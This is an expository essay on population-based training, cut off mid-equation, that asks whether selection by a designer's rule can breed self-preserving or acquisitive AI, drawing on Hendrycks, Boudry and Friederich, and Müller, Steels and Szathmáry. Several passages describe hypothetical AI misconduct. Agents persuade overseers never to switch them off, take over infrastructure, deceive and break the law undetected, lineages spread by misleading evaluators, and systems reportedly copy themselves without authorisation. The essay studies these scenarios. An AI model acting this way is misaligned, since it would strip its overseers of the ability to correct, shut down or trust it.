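# Can agents in population-based training influence their own selection?

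## How population-based training selects its members

Population-based training (PBT) trains many versions of one machine-learning system side by side. At intervals, a program compares them and replaces the weakest with copies of the strongest. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017), by Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues at DeepMind, introduced the method, mainly so that people would not have to choose training settings by hand.

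Because population-based training resembles natural selection, people have asked whether it could produce the drives to survive and to acquire things that evolution gave animals. Some people hold that evolution produced these drives only because an animal's own behaviour wins it resources and offspring, and that this condition is missing when a designer does the measuring and copying. Whether they are right depends on how much an agent can affect its own chances of being copied. That depends on details of the method, which are simpler than the biological terms suggest.

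### Weights, gradients and rewards

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as the pixels of a game screen, into an output, such as a joystick movement. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine which output each input produces. In a gradient step, the training program calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower some measure of performance, then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that improves it. Hyperparameters are settings chosen outside this procedure that control how it runs, such as the learning rate, which governs the size of each step.

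In reinforcement learning the network learns by trial and error. It serves as a policy, a rule that picks an action for each observation. The environment answers each action with a reward, which is just a number, and one run from start to finish (a single game, say) is an episode. Parker-Holder, Desai and colleagues (2021), in *Tuning Mixed Input Hyperparameters on the Fly for Efficient Population Based AutoRL*, write the quantity to maximise as

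$$J(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta} R(\tau),$$

the average total reward $R$ over the episodes $\tau$ that a policy with weights $\theta$ produces. The gradient step is then $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha \nabla_\theta J(\pi_{\theta_t})$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate.

Reinforcement learning is very sensitive to hyperparameters, which gradient descent does not set. Before PBT, a researcher could launch many runs in parallel with different settings and keep the best, but most of the computing power went to runs that were discarded. Or the researcher could do one run at a time and learn from each, which took a long time. PBT also starts many runs in parallel, but it changes them while they are still training.

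### The training loop

Each learning system in the population is a member, and each member occupies a slot, a fixed place with its own share of computing power (compute). The occupant of a slot can change while the slot stays. A program called a worker runs each slot. In the version that Jaderberg and colleagues used for Atari video games, now a common one, the worker repeats this cycle:

1. **Train.** It applies gradient steps to the member's weights, using the member's current hyperparameters.
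2. **Evaluate.** It measures the member and records a single number, the score. Here the score is the average reward over the last ten episodes.
3. **Test readiness.** It checks whether the member has trained long enough since the last check, between one and ten million actions in these experiments, for the current hyperparameters to have had a real effect.
4. **Copy**, which the paper calls "exploit". It ranks the whole population by score. If its own member falls in the bottom 20%, it picks a member at random from the top 20% and overwrites its own member's weights and hyperparameters with those.
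5. **Perturb**, which the paper calls "explore". It multiplies each copied hyperparameter by either 1.2 or 0.8, at random, and leaves the copied weights alone. Training then resumes.

At the end of the run the designer keeps the member with the highest score.

The 20% cut-off in step 4, known as truncation selection, is only one possible copying rule. Under another rule in the 2017 paper, the worker compares its member with one randomly chosen rival and copies the rival only if a statistical test on their last ten episodes favours it. A third rule drops the test and copies the rival whenever it scores higher. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (Borghi, Im and Pareschi, 2026), a mathematical treatment of PBT, uses a smooth rule in which a member's chance of being copied is proportional to $\exp(F)$, where $F$ is its score. Under this rule, any member can be replaced, but none is certain to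 be.

### The score and the training objective

Gradient steps require a differentiable measure of performance. The score can be a different measure, and it doesn't have to be differentiable. Jaderberg and colleagues require only that the two measures correlate.

*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* uses a toy example to show the effect of copying weights and perturbing hyperparameters. The true target is $Q = 1.2 - (\theta_0^2 + \theta_1^2)$, which peaks when both weights are zero. The gradient steps maximize a substitute, $1.2 - (h_0\theta_0^2 + h_1\theta_1^2)$, in which the hyperparameters $h_0$ and $h_1$ set how much each weight counts. Two members start with both weights at 0.9, one with $h = (1, 0)$ and the other with $h = (0, 1)$. Without copying or perturbation, each member drives one weight to zero and leaves the other unchanged, so both stall at a $Q$ of about 0.4. If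 the weaker member copies the stronger one's weights every four steps and slightly changes its hyperparameters, the pair reaches the true peak. Copying produced most of the improvement, and perturbation added a little.

The larger experiments used the same division. In the table, the first three baselines are random hyperparameter searches with the same number of workers, and the last two are heavily tuned single schedules.

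| Task | Members | Score used for copying | Without PBT | With PBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Lab, 3D mazes and puzzles | 40 | Reward in recent episodes | 93% of human level | 106% |
| Four Atari games | 80 | Reward in recent episodes | 147% of human level | 181% |
| StarCraft II mini-games | 30 | Reward in recent episodes | 36% of human level | 39% |
| English–German translation | 32 | BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation | 22.30 | 22.65 |
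| Image generation | 45 | Inception score from a small classifier | 6.45 | 6.89 |

For the games, copying and gradient steps both pushed towards more reward. For translation, the gradient steps followed a different objective from the copying rule, which used BLEU. Researchers usually cannot optimise BLEU directly by gradient, but copying let it influence the weights. The image experiment used one version of the Inception score for copying and reported another, shown in the table, because selecting on the reported score might have overfitted the models to it.

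A trait can spread through a PBT population in two ways. Gradient updates can build it into each member's weights separately, or it can arise in one member and spread when that member is copied. Copying depends on anything that affects the score, including things the gradient objective leaves out.

Selection also depends only on current scores, so plain PBT overwrites a low-scoring member even if it would later have overtaken the rest. In *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021) trained image classifiers and let PBT control the learning rate. Cutting the learning rate immediately raises accuracy, so members whose learning rate had dropped won the comparisons, and the population settled on low learning rates far too early. Schedules found this way reached 71.7% test accuracy, compared with 76.6% for a hand-tuned schedule. To correct this, Dalibard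 and Jaderberg instead scored some members on how fast copies of them improved.

### Compute per slot and compute per lineage

The designer of a standard PBT run sets the number of slots, the hardware behind each slot, how members are scored and the copying rule beforehand, and these stay constant throughout. The weights, hyperparameters and ancestry of the member in each slot change during the run. Borghi and colleagues keep the number of members constant in their equations with a subtracted term that removes one member for every copy made. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) ran eight members on eight machines with four Nvidia B200 processors each, and no member got more processors for a higher score.

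Each slot in a PBT population receives a constant amount of compute. A lineage, which is a set of weights together with all the copies that descend from it, receives more compute when it fills more slots. Jaderberg and colleagues' statement that in PBT "intermediate good models are given more computational resources" is therefore true of lineages.

Suppose a population has twenty slots and, for simplicity, all the workers check their ranking at the same moment. The bottom four are each replaced by a copy of a random member of the top four, so each top member gains one copy on average. Its lineage grows from one slot to two, or from 5% of the compute to 10%. If both descendants make the top four in the next round, the lineage can expect to gain two more slots. If its four members then fill the top four places, it takes all four replaced slots. If it keeps those places, it holds all twenty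 slots after six rounds in total, although no slot has received extra hardware.

In real runs, too, a single lineage takes over. Jaderberg and colleagues (2017) drew family trees for their image-generation and Atari populations and found that every final member descended from one initial member, though several rival branches lasted a long time. This would eventually happen even if scores were pure noise, because each copy has one source, so the number of founding lineages can fall but never rise. Luck also plays a part when scores are meaningful. Jaderberg and colleagues consider it a strength of PBT that when a member happens on a good discovery while exploring, it is soon copied into other slots and the whole population benefits.

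"Constant compute" also needs qualifying, because workers run at different speeds. Xu and colleagues point out that standard PBT compares each member's latest version, which favours members that have used more compute over members that have used it well. Their workers therefore compare members at equal accumulated running time. When a worker copies a stronger member into its slot, the slot keeps its own running time instead of taking the copied member's.

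### Who applies the rule

The workers carry out selection themselves, without a central process. Each worker writes its member's score and a saved copy of the member's weights to shared storage, reads the other members' scores there, and applies the copying rule to its own member. The papers describe this in words that suggest the member chooses. In the appendix to the 2017 paper, a member "may elect to restore its weights" from another member's saved copy, and Dalibard and Jaderberg write that a weak member discards its own state.

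In those sentences, "member" means the worker, a short program that follows a rule the designer wrote. The worker trains, measures and deletes the policy network. In the Atari experiments, the network received a screen image and returned a joystick movement. It never received the ranking, and it could not output a decision about copying. The networks in those experiments also did not play one another. A network's behaviour affected its score, and the worker applied its rule to that score to decide whether to copy.

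Members are not always measured under exactly the same conditions. In the system of Xu and colleagues, perturbation can change the temperature at which a language model answers the validation questions (how random its choice of words is) and, on some tasks, the permitted length of its messages. A member's score then partly reflects settings that it inherits along with its weights. The worker still draws these changes at random, the model does not control the draw, and the total evaluation budget per task stays the same.

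### Leagues

In league training, a related family of methods, members learn by playing each other and frozen past versions, and a scheduler chooses the opponents. Its simplest ancestor is self-play, where a system plays copies of itself. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that a system in self-play can get stuck in a cycle, forgetting how to beat its earlier versions. Playing all past versions equally often breaks the cycle but wastes many games on weak opponents. Many leagues therefore use prioritised sampling. The scheduler draws a frozen opponent $B$ from the pool with probability proportional to $f(p_B)$, where $p_B$ is the learner's chance of beating $B$. The designer picks the function $f$, for instance to favour opponents that the learner seldom beats. The best-known league produced AlphaStar, the StarCraft II system described in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II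 using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. League training is separate from PBT because a league does not have to overwrite any members, but a designer can combine the two. League training makes a member's results depend on which other members are in the population.

### Where populations are in use

Games are still the main setting for these methods. PBT's early successes included agents that played Quake III Capture the Flag at human level, and recent work on leagues also focuses on games. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) adds a frozen snapshot of the learner to its pool every 200 updates. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws 75% of a racing agent's opponents from its own history and the rest from twenty fixed policies. The poker system in *AlphaExploitem*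 (2026) trains against a league of fixed size whose members are rated like chess players, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a league for a fighting game with four other training methods. Researchers are also still revising PBT itself, as in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) and *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (2025).

Xu and colleagues write that PBT "has seen little use" in the later training stages of large language models, and their study is among the first systematic tests. They trained a model with 4 billion weights on logic puzzles, with rewards from an automatic checker. The gradient steps used the reward for each answer, while the copying used accuracy on a separate validation set. With well-tuned starting settings, eight PBT members averaged 77.6% on the final test, against 75.4% for eight independent runs with the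 same compute. With poor starting settings, the PBT members averaged 76.4% and the independent runs 40.9%. So far, on this benchmark at least, PBT seems more useful for protecting against bad hyperparameters than for producing much stronger models. Its advantage was larger on the other three benchmarks.

*PopuLoRA* (Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026) trains a population of small add-on sets of weights for one shared 7-billion-weight model. Some add-ons act as teachers, which write problems, and others as students, which solve them. A PBT loop replaces members of both groups. A single model that set its own problems drifted towards easy ones it could reliably solve, while the population's problems kept getting harder.

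Borghi and colleagues make the broader claim that modern machine learning increasingly resembles the evolution of a population. They include methods that average the weights of several finished models. This is a much looser sense of "evolution", since models don't have to compete for slots in simple averaging.

### Does this count as natural selection?

According to the biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, a population evolves by natural selection while three things hold: individuals differ (variation), the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness), and parents and offspring are alike in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this formulation perhaps the most commonly cited.

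PBT meets all three conditions. Members start with different random weights and usually different hyperparameters, and perturbation keeps adding differences. The copying rule makes more copies of members that score higher. A copy starts with exactly the same weights as its source, so it tends to score about as well.

Heredity in PBT is unusual because a copy receives all of its parent's trained weights, whereas an animal's genes do not pass on what it learned in life. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore liken PBT to "Lamarckian" algorithms, named after the pre-Darwinian theory that offspring inherit acquired traits. This does not disqualify PBT under Lewontin's criteria, which require a correlation between parent and offspring but no particular mechanism of inheritance. Lewontin says that cultural inheritance would serve as well as Mendelian.

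A member's score correlates imperfectly with the scores of its copies, and designers work to protect that correlation. In the Atari family trees, some perturbed copies scored far below their source even late in training. Noise also weakens the correlation, because copies of a member that scored well by luck will not repeat that luck. The statistical test in the 2017 paper guards against this. Xu and colleagues, whose validation sets were small, overwrite a member only when it trails the best by more than a set margin. When the gap is smaller, they change at most the member's hyperparameters.

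The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* collects several counterexamples that philosophers have found to Lewontin's conditions. Some populations meet the conditions but don't change, because selection holds them at a stable mixture of types. Others change without meeting the conditions. These are borderline cases of natural selection, while a PBT run in which one lineage is visibly displacing the rest is a clear case.

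Lewontin argues that natural selection does not require a struggle over scarce resources. For example, two strains of bacteria with different division times will undergo it in a flask with more broth than either can use. In PBT, slots are always scarce, because every copy replaces another member. The workers assign these slots by a rule the members had no part in, much as a breeder decides which pigeons will mate, so the members do not fight over them. Lewontin's conditions require some kinds to leave more descendants than others, for whatever reason, so a population can meet all of the conditions without any member gaining by taking something for itself.

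## The argument that designer-run selection does not breed self-interest

An animal has to win the food and territory it needs to raise young. A neural network in a PBT run wins neither, and so, the argument goes, PBT will not produce the drives that evolution gave animals. As a list of premises:

1. Acquisitive drives evolved because an organism's own behaviour wins it the resources from which it makes offspring.
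2. In PBT, the designer sets the slots, the compute and the metric.
3. So a member cannot steer its own selection.
4. Selection cannot favour a trait that does not affect selection.

Therefore PBT does not favour self-preservation or resource-seeking.

This version is a reconstruction. The published arguments behind it concern AI development in general, and some of them fit PBT better than others.

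Premise 1 is fairly standard biology. A vixen that catches more voles can raise more cubs, so traits that help her hunt, hold a territory and stay alive tend to spread. In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich say that an instinct for self-preservation and gathering resources increases reproductive success in virtually all circumstances. Their exceptions include social insects that die defending the hive and parents that risk their lives for their young. These animals help their relatives survive by dying or putting themselves in danger, so evolution favours self-preservation only as far as it leads to more descendants.

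Premise 2 holds for a standard PBT run. A successful lineage does gain compute as it fills more slots, but it does not have to gather that compute first, whereas the vixen needs the voles before she can have cubs. When a member scores well, the worker copies it, and the extra slot comes with the copy.

### Two readings of premise 3

"Steer" could mean two things in premise 3. If it means having any influence on whether the worker copies a member, the premise is false in any useful PBT run. A network that plays an Atari game better gets more points, ranks higher and leaves more copies. If behaviour made no difference to copying, copying would be random and could not improve the population.

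Or it could mean that a member influences its selection only through the score, by doing better or worse at the task as the designer set it. This is true of the Atari experiments, where the network had no access to the ranking, the copying rule or its rivals. But premise 4 then excludes only traits that leave the score unchanged, so the conclusion does not follow without a fifth premise, that self-preservation and resource-seeking do not raise the score.

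| What premise 3 means | Is it true of plain PBT? | Does the conclusion follow? |
|---|---|---|
| No influence at all | No | Yes |
| Influence only through the score | Yes | Only if self-preservation and resource-seeking do not raise the score |

The fifth premise is about the task, and it can easily be false. Suppose a game gives points for collecting apples and ends when the player's character dies. Policies that collect apples and avoid death will score well, and the workers will copy them. PBT then favours acquisitive, self-preserving behaviour inside the game, even though the designer chose the metric and ran every comparison. It is a separate question whether this behaviour has anything to do with wanting compute or wanting the network itself to survive.

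The argument also covers only the copying step, and nothing in the four premises rules out traits that come from the gradient updates.

### Drives as products of evolution

The idea behind premise 1 appears in Zador (2019), *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a well-known opinion piece in *Scientific American* by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI pioneer Yann LeCun. They argue that the impulse to dominate others comes from a survival instinct, which AI lacks because it never needed to evolve. *The Selfish Machine*, a later essay on the same question, quotes the key step in their argument, which is that in AI "intelligence and survival are decoupled", so people can use the intelligence however they like.

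This rules out only one source of survival instincts in AI. People who believe in instrumental convergence (the idea that staying in operation helps with almost any goal) think there is another. A more basic problem for PBT is that Zador and LeCun rely on AI systems not having gone through natural selection, while a PBT population does go through it, at least by Lewontin's criteria. Applying their conclusion to PBT therefore requires an argument that PBT is the wrong kind of selection to produce survival instincts.

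Eric Drexler makes a version of this argument in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*. He accepts that machine learning involves selection, but says that it acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures—not whole systems facing survival pressures". Configurations are selected for how well they perform on the tasks people care about. Organisms are different, he argues, because evolution required an unbroken physical chain of DNA copying going back billions of years. An organism that fails to maintain itself passes nothing on, so self-preservation comes before every other ability.

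Drexler's contrast fits ordinary training better than it fits PBT. In PBT, a worker replaces one complete set of weights with another, which looks much like a whole system failing to survive. But his point about maintenance still applies. An animal that stops eating dies, however good it is at everything else. A PBT member doesn't have to maintain itself, because the worker stores its weights and runs its training, and a high score is enough to keep it in its slot. Being good at self-maintenance therefore gives it no advantage unless the task requires it.

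### Competition as the selector

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) comes to nearly the opposite conclusion about AI development as a whole. He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition between companies and between countries weakens the effect of safety measures, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, meaning that they pursue their own interests with little regard for humans.

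Hendrycks illustrates this with a story he labels speculative. Companies give AI agents open-ended goals together with restrictions. One company tells its agent not to break the law, and a less scrupulous one tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law. The second agent has more options, and even if it seldom uses them, it comes out ahead when it does. Companies with weaker systems then copy the stronger ones. Hendrycks expects the agents that succeed over many rounds to be deceptive and power-seeking.

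At this stage of Hendrycks's story, no agent controls its own copying. People copy the agents that earn more for their owners. In PBT terms, an agent influences its selection only through its score, which here is profit, and that is enough to spread a harmful trait. If Hendrycks is right about what makes money, the fifth premise fails in his setting even though people make all the decisions.

Later in the story, the agents persuade their overseers never to switch them off, make themselves essential to power grids and financial systems, and run the projects that build the next AIs. By then premise 2 has failed too, since people no longer set the conditions of selection.

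A PBT run differs from this market in two important ways. A company can make a profit in many ways, some of them illegal, but there are far fewer ways to get a high score in an Atari game. Hendrycks also relies on competition to stop companies from choosing safer criteria. Within a single PBT run, no rival designer creates pressure to choose a less safe criterion, though the designer may work for a company that has rivals and may choose the metric with them in mind.

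### Breeding and control of reproduction

Boudry and Friederich wrote their paper largely to answer Hendrycks. They agree that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they think he shifts from a very broad sense of "natural selection" to a narrower one. Lewontin's conditions can hold whether or not anyone is doing the selecting. In their view, blind selection, where nobody chooses, can be expected to produce selfishness, but Hendrycks has not shown that AI is subject to it.

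To make the difference precise, Boudry and Friederich borrow the term "Darwinian spaces" from a 2009 book by Godfrey-Smith. Evolving populations differ along many dimensions, including how faithful copying is, how smoothly fitness changes with small changes in the organism, and how much success depends on an individual's own characteristics rather than on accident. Some populations are textbook cases of Darwinian evolution and others are marginal. Boudry and Friederich place the AI industry towards the marginal end. The last column of the table suggests that PBT belongs elsewhere.

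| Dimension | Textbook natural selection | The AI industry, according to Boudry and Friederich | Plain PBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | From a few parents, so family lines branch like a tree | Developers borrow freely across lines | Each copy has one source, so family lines branch like a tree |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often large redesigns | Small gradient steps and modest changes to hyperparameters |
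| Direction of changes | Undirected mutation | Partly deliberate, with engineers predicting effects | Gradient steps towards an objective, plus random perturbation |
| Selection | Nobody chooses | Developers, customers and regulators choose | A program applies the designer's rule |

PBT resembles biological evolution more closely than the AI industry does in its inheritance and the size of its steps, so it is harder to dismiss as evolution in name only. But Boudry and Friederich consider directedness the most important dimension, and within it they give more weight to guided selection than to guided variation. PBT is far from a textbook case of evolution in its directedness.

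The argument draws on a comparison between AI and domesticated animals. Biologists usually call a population domesticated when people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated in this sense, because most of them choose their own mates. Dogs are a clearer case. Breeders have selected many breeds for meekness and obedience, and a dog that attacks people may be put down or kept from breeding. Dogs meet all of Lewontin's conditions for evolution by natural selection, and the selection is often severe, but it works against aggression. In fighting breeds, selection favored aggression because the breeders wanted it.

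Boudry and Friederich argue that it adds nothing to say the genes of cocker spaniels manipulate humans into copying them by producing floppy ears, because we already know that people like floppy ears. Talking about "selfish" genes helps mainly when there is no breeder whose choices explain the outcome. By the same reasoning, saying that a PBT member "wants" to be copied explains very little when the worker copies whatever scores highest.

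Boudry and Friederich briefly discuss training methods like PBT. They acknowledge that developers may run evolution inside a contained environment, using genetic algorithms (programs that repeatedly vary and select candidate solutions), but say that human designers still decide whether to launch, abort or modify each digital entity. They also point out that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making varied copies of itself.

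In population-based training (PBT), designers control the run as a whole but have less control over each replacement, which a worker makes without human review. Dog breeders can reject an animal for something they never planned to measure, so a prize-winning dog that bites people will probably not become a popular sire. A PBT worker only compares scores, so it rejects bad behaviour only if that behaviour lowers the score.

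Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which breeders aim for a particular trait, from unconscious selection, in which people unintentionally change a breed by keeping the animals they prefer. PBT selects methodically for the score and unconsciously for anything that happens to raise it. As an example of breeding gone wrong through ignorance, Boudry and Friederich cite potato varieties that became poisonous when a dormant gene reactivated. They accept that AI systems are similarly opaque, but deny that opacity makes selection blind in the sense that favours selfishness.

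They also warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". AI systems are domesticated if people control which ones get copied, even if the selection criterion is bad. For example, an army could domesticate AI systems by selecting them for how well they kill.

Boudry and Friederich use the history of aviation to argue that even fierce competition can select for safety. Airlines compete for passengers who care about safety, and flying has become much safer. In their conclusion, they doubt that selfish AI would have an advantage as long as the enforced criteria are "orthogonal or antithetical" to those of blind selection. That condition is close to the missing fifth premise. It is plausible for a product that customers choose for its helpfulness, but less plausible for a PBT run in a game where players win by seizing territory.

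The fact that a human built the environment also does little to settle whether selection breeds self-interest. Boudry and Friederich quote a thought experiment by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which an army walls off a huge jungle and fills it with millions of robots and a robot factory. The robots fight for control of the factory, and the winners use it to make more of their own kind. The army designed the whole setup, but Boudry and Friederich treat this as truly Darwinian selection because each robot's own behaviour wins it the means of reproduction. A PBT run would be like this only if members could compete for the slots themselves.

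### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels took up the question in *Evolvable AI*, a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They discuss AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can evolve. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which humans set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. Boudry considers this equivalent to his own distinction between domestication and going feral.

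They cite decades of experiments in digital evolution as evidence for the dangers they see in ecosystem scenarios. These experiments, they write, show that selfish replication reliably leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems. One of their examples is Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Boudry writes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that Tierra has produced parasites, and parasites of those parasites, without humans imposing any selection criteria.

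Tierra is about as close as one can get to a PBT run with premise 2 removed. Both are populations of programs on a computer that a person set up. In Tierra, a program's own behaviour gets it the processing time and memory it needs to reproduce, while in PBT the worker allocates them by score. Complexity can't explain the difference in outcome, since Tierra's organisms are far simpler than a modern neural network.

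*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives two further reasons for concern about uncontrolled evolution. First, a self-replicating AI would use resources that people also need, so it could do harm without being especially clever, just as rabies manipulates its mammalian hosts without any intelligence. Second, unless control over reproduction is perfect, attempts to control it select for AIs that escape control, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. The authors therefore want human control over AI reproduction to be absolute.

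That second reason applies only if members of the population can reproduce outside the selection rule. In plain PBT, only the worker makes copies, so no trait lets a member reproduce on its own, and a member gains nothing by evading the worker.

### Can controlled breeding go wrong?

PBT falls under the breeder scenario. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, a commentary by the biologist Rob Brooks, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry grant that breeder-like control makes catastrophe less likely, but they think the comparison with farm animals is too comforting. People bred animals and plants for traits such as coat colour, milk or the size of a corn stalk, none of which helped them escape their breeders. Developers will select AI for cognitive ability, the trait that keeps humans in charge.

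Boudry replied in several places, first in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, May 2026), where he says that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. His main counterexample is chess. Developers have selected chess programs for strength for decades, and the programs now beat every human but are no harder to control than before. He concludes that a desire for dominance does not automatically come with ability, and that it arises only if somebody programs it in or after thousands of generations of blind selection.

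The chess case shows that greater ability need not make a system harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, and influencing its developers would not improve its rating. The case is therefore good evidence about PBT on Atari games, which are just as closed, but weaker evidence about selecting agents for open-ended work. It also doesn't support Boudry's claim that only direct programming or blind selection could produce a drive for dominance. His own example of fighting dogs illustrates that breeders can produce dominance by rewarding it.

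PNAS published a shorter version of Boudry's case in July as *Domesticated, not feral*. In *Reply to Boudry*, published the same month, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) stand by their claim that even human-controlled breeding can go wrong. They argue that as systems grow more complex, people will have to judge them by their outward behaviour ("phenotypic" evaluation). Such tests are bad at finding rare, catastrophic failures, and they say that a trade-off between usefulness and controllability makes the problem worse.

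Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, concedes that this is probably true and carries some risk. He adds that the same was true of all breeding until recently, since people selected dogs for millennia without knowing anything about genetics. The comparison shows that breeding without understanding the mechanism is not new, but it does little to show that rare failures are not a problem.

PBT evaluation is phenotypic in an extreme form, because it reduces a network's behaviour to a score. Suppose a network in the Atari experiments does something disastrous in one episode out of a thousand. The chance that this happens in the ten episodes behind any one score is about 1%, and even then the worker records only its effect on the reward. Copying will hardly ever select against such a trait, though it won't select for it either. The trait can still spread if a network that has it scores well for other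 reasons.

The two sides also disagree about whether selection by many separate people counts as breeding. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that Boudry and Friederich assume central control. If anyone can download a model, modify it and pass it on, they argue, users, hobbyists and competitors all shape what spreads. Even if the original company selected for docility, later users may select for virality or for getting past filters. Boudry replies that medieval crops and dog breeds also came from thousands of separate breeders. He says an AI that spreads because it is addictive may well do harm, but people still chose it for what it did for them, as with cigarettes.

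A PBT run usually has one designer and one rule, so it avoids this dispute. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a closer case. It picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests the result on benchmarks. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see it as moving towards an ecosystem. Boudry counts it as breeding, since people chose the coding benchmarks that largely decide which agents produce offspring. By that standard, PBT is clearly breeding too. However, an agent that rewrites its own code has more ways to influence its selection than an Atari network does, and how much influence it has depends only partly on who chose the benchmark.

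One of Boudry's later arguments applies much less well to PBT. He says that real deception requires something with a stake in the result. Genes have a stake because their future numbers depend on what they do, but a deployed language model has none because its spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. During a PBT run, though, the future number of copies does depend on behaviour. If misleading an evaluator raised the score, lineages that did it would spread, and they would have the kind of feedback loop that Boudry finds missing in deployed models. He could no longer say that the loop is absent, though he could still use the spaniel example to argue that the breeder's rule explains everything.

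### What still divides the two sides

Both sides want to prevent AI systems from reproducing in the wild, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry do not claim that today's AI is already evolving without human control, but the two sides disagree about how close that is. In their reply, Müller and colleagues cite reports that current systems have replicated without an explicit prompt and copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They accept that these abilities did not evolve, but say that they make a move to the ecosystem scenario possible. Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably go feral eventually. He expects something like the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, with no permanent winner.

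They also differ on what to do under uncertainty. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry appeal to the precautionary principle and want regulation before there is clear evidence of imminent danger. Boudry objects that the principle ignores the harm of going without a technology, and cites opposition to nuclear energy and genetically modified crops as examples. This has little relevance to PBT itself, where the question is what a particular rule selects for.

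Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter to PNAS later in July, argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone makes it measurable. They propose checking five properties of a deployed AI system:

- autonomous replication, or the creation of new instances
- heritable persistence of things such as memories, tools or policies
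- mechanisms for variation
- selection pressures, for example from rewards or benchmarks
- access to an environment through browsers, cloud resources, robots and the like

Rana and Singh designed the list for deployed agents, but it can also usefully be applied to PBT. An ordinary run on Atari games has heredity, variation and selection by reward, and it continually creates new instances. However, the members cannot start the copying themselves, and they have no access to the world outside the game. Giving them a browser or a command line, as developers now commonly do when training language-model agents, provides that access and may make it easier for them to start the copying.

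## What it means to influence one's own selection

Both readings of premise 3 depend on what it means for a member to influence its own selection. A causal definition works well here. A member influences its own selection if behaving differently would have changed the number of copies it left.

A member's number of copies is the number of slots that hold its weights just after a copying step. It is zero if a worker overwrote the member, one if the member only kept its slot, and two if its weights also went into another slot. Scores are noisy, and workers often pick at random among the top members, so the definition compares the average number of copies over this randomness.

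A small change in a member's behaviour may not change how many copies it leaves. Suppose a population has ten members and the top two replace the bottom two. A member in fifth place could play slightly better and still leave one copy. But it would have left two if it had played well enough to finish in the top two, and none if it had played so badly that it finished in the bottom two, so it does have influence over its selection.

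The biologist Richard Dawkins used much the same idea in 1982. His "active replicators" have some causal influence on their probability of being copied. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that natural selection occurs wherever there are active replicators whose line of descendants can continue indefinitely. On this view, every selection process involves such influence, even the simplest, so networks can have it as well as animals.

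### Copying without influence

If the workers ignored the scores and copied members at random, biologists would call the resulting change drift. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* illustrates it with a blindfolded person who draws coloured balls from an urn. A small handful may contain a higher share of red balls than the urn does, although nothing favoured red. Millstein (2007), in *7 Things You Should Believe About Drift and Selection*, counts a process as selection if heritable physical differences between individuals are causally relevant to differences in their reproductive success, and as drift if they are not.

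Brandon (2005), in *The difference between selection and drift*, objected that an earlier version of Millstein's account left most real biological cases uncategorised. This is less of a problem in PBT, because a designer wrote the copying rule and anyone can check whether it uses the scores.

Drift can be fast in populations as small as those in PBT. If five of the ten members start every game by turning left, and the workers randomly choose two members to copy and two to overwrite, the number of left-turners rises in about a third of rounds, falls in about a third, and stays the same in the rest. If nothing else changes the habit, eventually all ten members turn left or none does, with equal probability.

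Skill at the game would drift in the same way. So if premise 3 means that members have no influence at all, it is true only of runs in which copying has no benefit.

Jaderberg and colleagues have evidence that copying helps. In one set of experiments on DeepMind Lab, they let workers copy weights but not hyperparameters. Scores still improved somewhat over random search because the workers spread the weights of networks that played well.

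### The Price equation

To measure how much of a change in a population comes from copying, biologists use an equation named after George Price. Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, write it as

$$\Delta \bar z = \operatorname{Cov}\!\left(\frac{w_i}{\bar w},\, z_i\right) + \frac{\operatorname{E}(w_i \delta_i)}{\bar w}.$$

Here $z_i$ is the amount of some trait in member $i$, and $\Delta \bar z$ is the change in the population's average from one generation to the next. The number of copies that member $i$ leaves is $w_i$, with average $\bar w$. Finally, $\delta_i$ is the difference between the trait in those copies and the trait in member $i$ itself. A PBT run has a constant number of slots, so members leave one copy each on average. This makes $\bar w = 1$, and the equation becomes

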